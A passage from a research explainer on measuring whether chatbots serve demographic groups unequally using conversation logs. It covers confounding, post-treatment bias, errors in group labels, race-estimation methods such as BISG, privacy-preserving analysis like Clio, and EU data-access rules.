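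Adjusting for the request does not fix this problem, which comes from measurement rather than confounding. The problem also applies to newer systems. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) uses viewing time, clicks and follow-up searches to estimate satisfaction with AI-written search summaries. In *Mind the Style* (2026), people who often used chatbots were more satisfied with a conversation but less likely to succeed at their task. If one group has more experience with chatbots, its members may look better served while getting worse results. Explicit ratings have a similar weakness. According to *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), they reflect users' expectations more than the model's performance.

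A researcher can avoid some of this by having someone grade the replies without knowing who the users were. They can also ask a sample of users from each group whether they were satisfied, then check whether the behavioral signal predicts their answers equally well in every group. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) used people's own reports in this way and found that their next messages only partly revealed dissatisfaction. Changes from a person's earlier behavior and style seemed to be useful clues, so it may help to compare each user's messages with their own earlier ones.

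### Controlling for something the model has already changed

Adjusting for more features can make an estimate worse. Suppose two groups send identical requests, but a chatbot's first reply fails for 10 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. Everyone whose first reply fails asks again, and 20 percent of these second attempts fail in each group, so 2 percent of group A and 6 percent of group B leave without an answer.

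Now suppose a researcher controls for conversation length. Among people who asked once, everyone in both groups got an answer. Among people who asked twice, 20 percent of each group left without one. The adjusted gap is zero because the chatbot's worse service to group B is what made their conversations longer. Statisticians call this post-treatment bias, which arises when a researcher controls for something the treatment has already changed.

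Whether a feature comes before or after the treatment depends on whose decision the researcher is studying. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a police officer who arrests people and a prosecutor who then reads the files and decides whom to charge. They argue that data on arrested people alone can reveal discrimination by the prosecutor. Other researchers had argued otherwise, because the arrests might themselves be discriminatory. But the arrest comes after the officer perceives the person's race and before the prosecutor does, so even a biased police report is already in the file when the prosecutor opens it. A researcher can therefore estimate the prosecutor's own discrimination if the data include everything that influenced the prosecutor, though the estimate leaves out any discrimination by the police.

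Gaebler and colleagues applied this approach to felony arrests in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51 percent of the Black people arrested and 50 percent of the white people. After adjustment for features such as the alleged offense and criminal history, the rate for Black people was 0.8 percentage points lower than for white people, with a 95 percent interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. Prosecutors charged 51 percent of the men and 45 percent of the women, and adjustment reduced that gap to 2.5 points.

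A user's first message comes before any reply from the model, so a researcher can safely control for its topic when comparing replies. The second message may already be a reaction to a bad first reply. Restricting a study to first messages avoids this problem but misses any unfair treatment that builds up over a conversation.

Researchers who study a language model also have an advantage over those who study prosecutors, because a complete log contains all the text the model received. Controlling for the full text would in principle leave no unmeasured confounder, but almost no two messages are identical, so researchers would find few matching messages from different groups to compare. They have to reduce the text to a few features, such as topic and difficulty, and the features they leave out can still confound the comparison.

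In the matching step of the Bing audit, Mehrotra and colleagues inferred what a user had wanted from the final successful click, which came after Bing had shown its results. Requiring that click removed the searches in which users found nothing useful. If Bing had failed younger users more often, many of those failures would be missing from the matched data. The small age differences after matching are therefore weaker evidence of equal service than they first appear. The other two methods did not require a successful click, and both found that older users did slightly better.

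### When wording is part of the unfairness

Under the timing rule, researchers can control for how a person writes without causing post-treatment bias, because the wording comes before the reply. But doing so can hide the unfairness the study is meant to find.

Controlling for how people word their questions can hide unfair treatment. Harvey and colleagues found that Rufus, Amazon's chatbot, failed on 69 percent of product questions without a form of "to be" and 6 percent of those with one. If one group left out the verb in 30 percent of its questions and another in 2 percent, Rufus would fail on about 25 percent of the first group's questions and about 7 percent of the second's. A log study that controlled for the missing verb would report no gap, even though the first group got much worse answers to the same questions.

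Less fluent English can also lead to lower-scoring replies. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real user requests in Chinese and had a language model translate them into English at different levels of fluency. They tested 34 models on 5,000 of the translations. When one aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary or spelling and punctuation, was one point higher on a four-point scale, replies scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. By comparison, replies from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

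Less fluent prompts may get worse responses partly because of what they ask. Fluency included how fully a prompt developed its ideas, and a vague prompt gives a model less to work with. But spelling and punctuation still mattered when Zhou and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings. A log study that controlled for spelling would remove that effect and make the service to less fluent writers of English look better than it is.

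What researchers should control for depends on what they are testing. If they are testing whether a model reacts to a sign of identity, such as a name, they should hold the wording of requests fixed. If they are testing whether people who want the same thing get equally good help, they should control for what people want but not for how they ask for it. What people want and how they ask are hard to separate in a log, because a short, vague request may come from someone who wants a short answer or from someone who struggles to write a longer request.

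Even controlling for topic can hide a real failure. Mehrotra and colleagues imagine a search engine that gives poor results for questions about retirement planning. Older people ask more of these questions, so they get worse service overall. If a researcher compares older and younger people who typed the same retirement question, both get poor results and the gap disappears. The comparison correctly shows that the search engine treats the two alike, but it misses the company's failure to serve a topic that matters more to one group. If researchers report the gap before adjustment, after adjusting for topic, and after also adjusting for wording, readers can see how much each step removes.

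### Refusals as a natural experiment

Researchers can partly avoid confounding by using the randomness in language models' responses. A model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another, more or less at random. Kireyev used this randomness to measure how refusals affect users. In one case, ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 began with the same request for an episode of a cartoon series. The model refused nine times and complied once.

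Exact repeats are scarce, so Kireyev also matched prompts with similar content and similar scores from a program that detects risky requests. The main analysis used all the risky prompts. One statistical model estimated the chance that each prompt would be refused, and others estimated the chance that the user would send another message after a refusal or an answer. Combining the two kinds of model protects against some errors in either. Because similar prompts are not identical, the analysis still assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both whether a prompt is refused and whether the user sends another message.

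The study covered 19 combinations of model and log across 15 models, and 13 of the combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Adjustment often changed the estimate a lot. Koala-13b users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap fell to about 3 points after adjustment. The people who sent the riskiest prompts tended to leave early whatever the model replied.

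Overlap was a problem for the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68 percent of risky prompts, and nearly half of all its risky prompts had an estimated chance of refusal above 90 percent. It answered so few prompts similar to these that the estimate was too imprecise for the main results.

GPT-3.5-turbo users seemed 8.2 points more likely to continue after a refusal, though the 95 percent interval ran from −5.9 to 22.2. The estimate fell to 1.9 points when Kireyev compared only prompts from different users. Many users were trying to get around the refusal. Of the messages sent after a refusal, 41 percent were empty, which made the model try again, and 78 percent of the rest repeated or escalated the request. Sending another message is therefore a poor sign of satisfaction among users like these.

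The study measures how people react to refusals, not whether a model refuses some groups more often. The model's randomness affects who gets a refusal, but it does not assign people to groups. Comparing identical prompts would not reveal unequal treatment by a simple chatbot either, because if the model receives only the same first message from two people, it can treat them differently only by chance. To study unequal refusals, a researcher would need to know which groups users belong to, and the model would need to receive some cue, such as a stored name, an earlier conversation or a dialect. The comparison between groups would then face the same confounding as any other log study.

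A researcher could also ask whether refusals drive away one group more than another. They would need a separate estimate for each group, with enough refused and answered prompts in both. Suppose Kireyev's method gives an estimate with standard error s for a whole log, and the log splits evenly into two groups. Each group's estimate then has a standard error of about √2 × s, and the difference between them has a standard error of √(2s² + 2s²) = 2s. The researcher would need about four times as many conversations to measure the difference as precisely as the overall effect. They would also have to check that leaving means the same thing in both groups, since people with more chatbot experience may know how to reword a refused request instead of leaving.

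## Who is in the logs and which group they belong to

The adjustments in the last section assume that a log includes the people a researcher wants to compare and records each person's group, but real logs often meet neither condition.

### Who uses the public chatbots

People could use the chatbots behind the two public logs, WildChat and LMSYS, without creating an account. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. Users had to agree twice to the collection and publication of their chats. In just over a year, the researchers gathered about a million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, of which 22 percent were in the United States, 16 percent in Russia and 10 percent in China.

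Zhao and colleagues think most WildChat users probably had ties to the IT industry. Links on Reddit brought in members of particular forums, and anonymity may have attracted people with requests they would not make under their own names. More than 10 percent of users' messages set off at least one of two automatic toxicity filters. One prompt, written to make the model produce pornography, appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes WildChat as probably the best public dataset of its kind, even though it does not represent ChatGPT users in general.

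Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, describe most users of the LMSYS site as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Nearly half of the million conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an open model from the site's default family, and only 7,304 were with GPT-4. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that visitors tended to send adversarial and explicit prompts early in a session. A researcher who studies only first messages to avoid post-treatment bias will therefore probably see a disproportionate share of these prompts.

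The log also overrepresents English. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) found in *Whose Facts Count?* that 76.3 percent of 600 sampled LMSYS conversations were in English, and compared this with an estimate that English speakers make up 25.9 percent of internet users. The comparison is rough because many people write to chatbots in a second language. About 53 percent of messages in WildChat are in English.

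Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a later, larger version of WildChat with private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They sampled about 12,000 people who started using Copilot's English-language interface between April and September 2024. The table shows what people who were active on ten days or fewer talked about.

| Topic | Share of Copilot conversations | Share of WildChat conversations |
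|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's occasional users had interests more like those of Copilot's heaviest users. A chatbot that gave one group worse travel advice could therefore look fair in WildChat, because hardly anyone there asks about travel.

WildChat identifies users by coded internet addresses, so it is hard to tell how many people the log contains. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 95 percent of the "users" in the larger version of WildChat had only one conversation. Some of these users may be the same person on different networks, and several people can share one address.

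Some of the traffic came from automated scripts rather than people chatting. Hicke and Tomlinson found many prompts that followed identical templates for jobs such as translation, especially in the later months. They removed 3,099 addresses that were probably shared or unusually busy, which cut 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) filtered out repeated wording, which reduced about 1.02 million English conversations to 248,000. An average over all conversations may mostly reflect how the chatbot treats a few automated scripts. Averaging within each user first, as Hicke and Tomlinson did, limits this problem.

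### Company logs and donated histories

A company's own logs contain more ordinary users but also have gaps. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT sampled messages from logged-in adults on consumer plans, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. An update from OpenAI (2026) also excludes its coding tool and its products for companies and schools. If men are more likely than women to have a work account, for example, a study of consumer plans would miss more of men's professional requests than of women's.

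The users also change over time. Among ChatGPT users whose first names OpenAI could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. If a gap between men and women narrowed over those months, the model might have become fairer, or the women who joined later might have asked easier questions. The second explanation is plausible because Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users changed little and that most changes in how people used it came from new users with different habits.

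Researchers can avoid relying on companies by asking people to donate their chat histories. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants used their right under European data protection law to obtain their data, then donated 138,000 conversations and answered a survey. They gave their gender, age and country in the survey, so the researchers did not have to guess these.

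The donors had also written most of their messages before they knew about the study. WildChat's users knew from the start that researchers might publish their chats, which may have changed what they wrote. Donors' conversations were longer, averaging 6.0 messages and replies, compared with 2.6 for a sample of similarly active WildChat users.

However, Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excluded anyone who gave up on ChatGPT early because of poor answers. People who will hand over years of private chats for a few dollars may also be unusual. Only four donors were 65 or older. With 109 women and 183 men, a comparison of users' average outcomes has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about a third of a standard deviation, so it could easily miss a smaller one.

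### When badly served users leave

Bad service can drive away the users whose requests would reveal it in a log. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups start using a chatbot, and everyone sends the same number of requests. The chatbot serves 100 people in group A and 300 in group B badly, failing on half of their requests, and it fails on 10 percent of everyone else's. After a month, 80 percent of the badly served users leave.

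| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Badly served users at the start | 100 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Failure rate at the start | 14.0% | 22.0% |
| Badly served users who stay | 20 of 920 | 60 of 760 |
| Failure rate among those who stay | 10.9% | 13.2% |

The gap falls from 8 points to about 2, although the chatbot has not improved for anyone. A company that looked only at current users might mistake the smaller gap for progress.

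A gap can also appear when users leave. Suppose the chatbot serves 300 people in each group badly, so both groups start with a failure rate of 22 percent. If 80 percent of these people in group A switch to a competitor while those in group B stay, perhaps because they cannot afford to switch, A's failure rate falls to 13.2 percent and B's remains at 22. The log then shows a gap of almost 9 points between groups that the chatbot treated equally.

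A company can check for this by following everyone who joined in a given month, including those who left. In the first example, 8 percent of group A and 24 percent of group B left, which is a warning even if failure rates look similar among the two groups' current users. The company can also compare the groups' failure rates in each person's first few conversations, before many people have had a reason to leave. Neither check covers people who never tried the chatbot because of what they had heard about it.

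Direct evidence that bad service drives people away from chatbots is limited. Kireyev's study of refusals measured whether people left a conversation, not whether they left the service. Hicke and Tomlinson found that people who went on to use Copilot on many days completed more of their tasks than occasional users did, even early on. This is consistent with failures driving people away, but the heavier users may simply have asked for more concrete things. The measure of completion was also rough, as two human annotators agreed on only 62 percent of the conversations they checked.

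### Errors in group labels

Companies often know little about their users' identities. OpenAI reports usage by the age people state and by whether their first names are typically masculine or feminine. One of its analyses, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, leaves out messages from people whose names are neither. Any method of guessing users' groups makes mistakes, and even random mistakes distort a comparison.

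Suppose two equally large groups have failure rates of 10 and 18 percent, a gap of 8 points. Software then gives a random 25 percent of the people in each group the wrong label:

failure rate of people labeled A = 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 18 = 12%

failure rate of people labeled B = 0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 10 = 16%

The measured gap is 4 points, half the true one. For two equal groups with a random error rate of e:

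measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

A researcher who knows the error rate can recover the true gap by dividing the measured 4 points by 0.5, which gives 8. The measured gap shrinks more when one group is small. If group B makes up 10 percent of users, the same error rate means that three quarters of the people labeled B really belong to A, and the measured gap falls to 1.7 points.

Random errors in group labels don't change which group appears to fare worse, but errors linked to the outcome may. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people who send one request each, and the chatbot fails 100 people in A and 180 in B. The software labels everyone in A correctly but puts 250 people from B into A. The measured gap then depends on how many of those 250 got a failed reply.

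| Failed replies among the 250 mislabeled people | Rate for people labeled A | Rate for people labeled B | B minus A, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (random errors) | 11.6% | 18.0% | +6.4 |
| 0 | 8.0% | 24.0% | +16.0 |
| 90 | 15.2% | 12.0% | −3.2 |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows, yet the measured gap can be twice the true gap or in the opposite direction. Knowing that a label is 87.5 percent accurate is therefore little help in judging whether a fairness study can rely on it.

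### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Lenders have dealt with missing group labels for years, because US law generally bars them from asking applicants for credit cards and car loans about race. Their regulators have estimated race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address with census data. BISG supported the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*).

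For a person with surname s who lives in place g, the estimated probability of belonging to racial group r is:

P(r | s, g) = P(s | r) × P(g | r) × P(r) ÷ [sum of the same product over all racial groups]

Here P(s | r) is the share of group r with that surname, P(g | r) is the share of group r who live in that place, and P(r) is the group's share of the population. Suppose a neighborhood is 30 percent Black and 70 percent white, and 0.6 percent of Black people and 0.1 percent of white people have a certain surname. The products are proportional to 0.30 × 0.006 = 0.0018 and 0.70 × 0.001 = 0.0007. The probability that a resident with this surname is Black is 0.0018 ÷ 0.0025, or 72 percent.

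The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname and place are unrelated. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that this assumption can fail for broad categories. For example, Americans of Indian, Chinese and Filipino descent all count as Asian but have different surnames and live in different places.

The census also often undercounts minorities, and its surname tables leave out rare names, as Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) note in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*. In addition, a chatbot's users may not resemble the population of their neighborhoods. WildChat and LMSYS don't include surnames or street addresses, so only a company that holds those details could use BISG on its logs.

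### Why accurate probabilities can give the wrong gap

A measured disparity can be misleading even when the probabilities of group membership are correct. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) studied two ways of using these probabilities. Thresholding assigns a person to a single group if the probability for that group is high enough. Weighting counts each person partly in each group, so someone with a 70 percent chance of belonging to A counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B.

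Suppose a city has a rich neighborhood with 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one with 30 from A and 70 from B. With a threshold of 50 percent, a researcher who knows only where people live will label everyone in the rich neighborhood A and everyone in the poor one B. The table shows how far A's loan approval rate exceeds B's for three lenders. The first two lenders are Chen and colleagues' examples, and the third reverses the second lender's preference.

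| Lender | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighborhood, 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Approves 80% of A and 70% of B in the rich neighborhood, 30% of A and 20% of B in the poor one | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

Thresholding exaggerates the gap in all three cases because it counts successful applicants from group B as members of A, and unsuccessful applicants from A as members of B. Weighting gives the right answer for the first lender, which treats neighbors alike. It understates the gap for the third, which favors group A within each neighborhood. Chen and colleagues derive the general error:

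weighted rate for group r − true rate = −[average covariance between belonging to r and a good outcome, among people with the same proxies] ÷ [share of people in r]

The covariance is positive when members of r do better than other people with the same surname and address. The error is zero if race makes no further difference among people who share both. If one group does worse within every combination of surname and address, weighting always understates the gap. Weighting would therefore make a chatbot that treats similar people differently by race look fairer than it is, and this is the case where an accurate estimate matters most.

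Chen and colleagues checked this with about 17 million US mortgage applications, which do record race. When the applicant's location was the only proxy for race, thresholding exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 left 63 percent of applicants without a label, up from 6.5 percent, and generally made the exaggeration worse. They warn that a low threshold is not necessarily safe, because two opposite errors happened to cancel here.

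Kallus and colleagues consider a researcher who has one dataset with proxies and outcomes and another with proxies and race, but none that links race to outcomes. They conclude that many different racial gaps in outcomes usually fit both datasets equally well.

The third lender shows how wide the range can be. It approved 77 of the 100 people in the rich neighborhood. At most 30 of these were in group B, so between 47 and 70 were in group A. In the poor neighborhood it approved 23 people, and anywhere from none to all of them could be in A. Across the city, A therefore had between 47 and 93 of the 100 approvals, so the true gap could be anything from 6 points in B's favor to 86 points in A's. Kallus and colleagues recommend reporting this whole range, which narrows with better proxies or defensible extra assumptions. If it still includes zero, as it does here, it is impossible to tell from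 the data which group fared worse.

### Corrections that need extra information

McCartan and colleagues narrow the answer to a single estimate by adding an assumption. They suppose that among people of the same race who live in the same place, surname has no relation to the outcome. Differences between surnames can then reveal the effect of race. For instance, if 90 percent of a neighborhood's users with one surname are Black and 10 percent of those with another are, and the chatbot fails them 20 and 12 percent of the time, the estimated racial gap is:

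(20 − 12) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 10 points

Their method, BIRDiE, combines many such comparisons. They tested it on North Carolina's voter records, which list race. The true gap between white and Black voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The estimate from the most common BISG-based method was 24.1 points, and BIRDiE's was 48.5.

McCartan and colleagues caution that the assumption fails if surnames directly affect the outcome. A company could defend it for a chatbot that never receives users' surnames. If the chatbot does receive them, using the method means assuming that it doesn't react to surnames, which is what a name-swap audit is meant to test.

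Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues instead combine census data with a smaller sample of people from the setting under study, whose race and outcomes the researcher knows. They use the outcome to help predict race, which improved estimates of disparities in home loan and voter data. A chatbot company could collect such a sample by surveying users, though the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

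### Inferring identity from the conversation

When a log has no names or addresses, one option is to have a language model guess which groups the writers belong to. Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested how well this works in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They collected ChatGPT histories from 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed messages in which people explicitly stated their identity. They then asked an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, to infer each person's gender, age group and country from the remaining messages.

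| Group | People | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| India | 456 | 95% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% |
| Aged 45 or older | 59 | 0% |

The model misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men, and often placed Nigerians and Pakistanis in the United States or Britain. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of its explanations and found four recurring stereotypes. The model associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and contemporary interests with young people. A model's explanation may not reveal what produced its guess, but the errors fit these patterns. A newer model might make fewer errors.

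Such errors are especially risky in a fairness study because the text that determines the label also affects the quality of the reply. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women each send one request, and half of each group ask about something technical. The chatbot fails on 20 percent of the men's technical requests, 30 percent of the women's, and 5 percent of other requests from either group. Software labels every woman who asks a technical question as a man and makes no other mistakes, so it correctly identifies half of the women, as Llama did.

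| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Failure rate by inferred label | 18.3% | 5.0% |

Women actually fare 5 points worse, but in the log they appear to fare 13 points better. Adjusting for topic doesn't reveal the real gap, because the log now contains no technical requests from people labeled as women, and the two groups' failure rates are equal on other requests. After adjusting, the researcher would find no unfairness.

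Labeling errors can also exaggerate a gap between groups. Of the users Llama labeled Nigerian, 99 percent were Nigerian, but it missed a quarter of the Nigerians, and its explanations suggest that it was more likely to miss fluent writers. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens found that less fluent English tends to draw lower-scoring replies. A study that compared users labeled Nigerian with users labeled American could therefore overstate the gap between the two countries, despite the first label's precision.

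The chatbot's replies can also affect the label. Zaman and Garimella gave Llama only the users' messages, but many of those messages respond to an earlier reply. If a chatbot gives women simpler explanations and they stop asking technical questions, the treatment has changed the messages used to infer their gender. A researcher could infer the label from a person's earlier conversations and measure failures in later ones. This would only partly separate the label from the treatment, because people tend to keep making the same kinds of requests, as Hicke and Tomlinson found.

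Inferred labels do suit the narrower question of how a chatbot treats people who seem to be women. Tonneau and colleagues found that a model's answers can depend on what it infers about a user. A model that treats women worse may therefore spare women it misidentifies as men and penalize men it misidentifies as women. But a company that wants to know how well it serves its actual female users needs to ask at least some users their gender. It should then check the accuracy of its labels separately for failed and successful replies, because an overall accuracy rate could hide the fact that the software mislabeled most of the women who received failed replies.

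## Privacy and legal limits on access to logs

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and quarrels at work, so the companies that hold the logs let few people read them. Staff and outside researchers often have to work from summaries. Regulators and courts can demand more, and users can export their own conversations and share them with anyone.

### How Clio summarizes private conversations

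Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use its chatbot, Claude, without having anyone read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Clio turns the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and uses these to group similar conversations into clusters.
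3. It drops any cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. A model looks at examples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

"Private" here includes anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. Analysts can then browse the clusters and compare, for example, how often Claude refused requests in each.

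Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94 percent of them in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. They also found no private details in the final summaries of 5,000 real conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. These are good results for a study of topics, but they don't show that Clio could tell which users are women or which answers were wrong. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) later found in *CLIOPATRA* that protections like Clio's can leak private information.

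The Clio study excluded business customers, including everyone who used Claude through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to a model. An employer's résumé screener built on Claude would therefore not appear in the data. This makes Clio better suited to studying fairness toward Claude's own users than toward people whom businesses ask Claude to judge.

### What outside researchers receive

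In August 2026, Anthropic reported that three outside groups had used the system, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. The groups were a lab at Stanford, a lab at Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each wrote its own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. They studied how people work with Claude, how people feel while using it and how much time it saves programmers. None set out to compare how Claude treats different demographic groups.

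Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the conditions under which independent researchers studied Claude usage. Anthropic ran the researchers' questions on its own servers and gave them only cluster descriptions and counts. It could review their work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that might help people misuse Claude, but it could not stop them from publishing unflattering results. Its staff removed or redacted less than 5 percent of the clusters in each study.

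The researchers could not check Claude's answers against the conversations. They first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the text, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's logs. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that the wording had confused the model. Anthropic also warns that if a question asks for a fault in every conversation, Claude will find one, even in conversations where it behaved well.

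A researcher who sees only totals cannot check for mislabeled users. This is a serious problem for a fairness study, because mislabeled users can reverse an apparent gap. Each study also drew a separate sample from a fixed period, so researchers could not follow people who joined in the same month to see who left.

### What aggregation hides about small groups

Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the clusters it planned to publish. They could not identify anyone, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially", which would protect users better but hide more about small groups.

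Suppose researchers study a million chats, each from a different person, and one group sends 1 percent of them. The system hides any count below 50, a threshold that Annamalai and colleagues use as an example.

| | Chats | Share with a harmful reply | Harmful replies | Shown to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | No |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 0.01% | 99 | Yes |

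The chatbot harms the small group ten times as often, but the researchers see only the harm to everyone else. The 109 harmful replies could form a cluster large enough to report, but Anthropic also hides any overlap between clusters that contains too few users. The breakdown by group would therefore leave out the ten harmful replies to the small group. The researchers would need about 5 million chats to expect 50 cases from that group, 20 times as many as each team had in Anthropic's pilot.

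Anthropic acknowledges that researchers can sometimes work out a hidden count by subtraction, which here gives 109 minus 99, or 10. They would still have no description of what went wrong in those ten chats, and ten cases give only a rough estimate of the small group's rate, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.05 to 0.18 percent.

Thresholds cause fewer problems when the outcome is common. If a model refused 1 percent of the small group's 10,000 requests, there would be 100 refusals, enough to report. A company could also sample more heavily from small groups before it applies the threshold. With 50,000 chats from this group, researchers could expect 50 harmful replies at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

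Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Adding or removing one person's data may change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. A company can meet this limit by adding random noise to each count. If each person adds at most one to the count, a standard method uses noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1. The noise must hide one person's presence in a group of any size, so it is as large for small groups as for big ones. In the example above, it would blur the small group's rate by 14/10,000, or 0.14 percentage points, which is more than the rate itself, but everyone else's rate by only 14/990,000, or 0.0014 points. Tamkin and colleagues did not use differential privacy in Clio because it is hard to apply to written descriptions.

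### How LinkedIn compares racial groups without keeping labels

LinkedIn used differential privacy in a study of race. Only about 6 percent of its US members had stated their race in its survey, and they were not a random sample. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) combined the survey with BISG, which estimates race from a surname and an address.

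When LinkedIn tests whether one of its AI systems makes more mistakes for Black members than for white ones, one part of the company has the information for estimating race and another has the system's results for each member. LinkedIn adds noise to the survey answers and calculates each member's racial probabilities only when a test needs them. The two sides then use secure two-party computation, which calculates a joint result from encrypted data without either side seeing the other's, and decrypt only the totals for each racial group. LinkedIn deletes individual members' data as soon as it has been processed, and members can opt out.

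The researchers rejected a simpler design that would have stored a table of survey answers with noise already added. The noise would have given some members the wrong race, and LinkedIn did not want to keep false labels attached to real people.

Airbnb used a different approach in Project Lighthouse, which measured whether hosts accepted bookings less often from guests of some perceived races. An outside partner estimated how people would perceive each guest's race. Perceived race suits this question well because hosts can react only to the race they perceive.

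Encryption protects LinkedIn's members, but it does not correct the errors that BISG can introduce into a measured gap.

### EU rules on using sensitive data to find bias

European data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including race, religion and health. Sex and age are not on the list, so a company in Europe faces fewer legal obstacles to comparing men with women than to comparing racial groups.

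The EU's AI Act originally let only the makers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, use this protected data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that rule with Article 4a, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The article also covers organizations that use high-risk systems, and the makers and users of other AI systems, including ordinary chatbots. The regulation's preamble explains that an organization can introduce bias by how it uses a system, and that systems outside the high-risk category can also discriminate.

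A company has to meet six conditions:

- It could not do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymized data.
- It limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
- It lets only authorized people see the data and keeps a record of access.
- It does not give any other party access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period has ended, whichever comes first.
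- It records why it needed the data.

The condition about synthetic data affects the choice between a log study and a name-swap audit. A company that only wants to measure the effect of a name may struggle to show that it needs data on real users' race, because an audit can measure that effect with invented people. It has a stronger case if it wants to know whether its Black users get worse answers, which an audit with invented people cannot measure.

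Other conditions limit what the company can do with the data. It cannot rely on Article 4a to share users' race with outside researchers. If it deletes the data after fixing a problem, it will find it harder to check a year later whether the problem has returned.

These limits exist for a good reason, since a leaked file linking people's race to their private conversations could do great harm. In January 2026, two European data protection bodies recommended allowing the use of such data to detect bias only where strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reported. But a company without the data may never learn that it serves one group worse than another. Article 4a leaves this conflict unresolved because it permits the maker of an ordinary chatbot to look for bias but does not require it to.

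### Access under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, gives outside researchers a right to some data from the largest platforms and search engines. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

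*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways researchers can use the law to get data. They can ask a company for data that are already public, which will be of little use for studying private chats. If a national regulator has vetted them, they can also request data the company keeps private, provided they need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU. These risks include harm to fundamental rights, so a study of discrimination could qualify.

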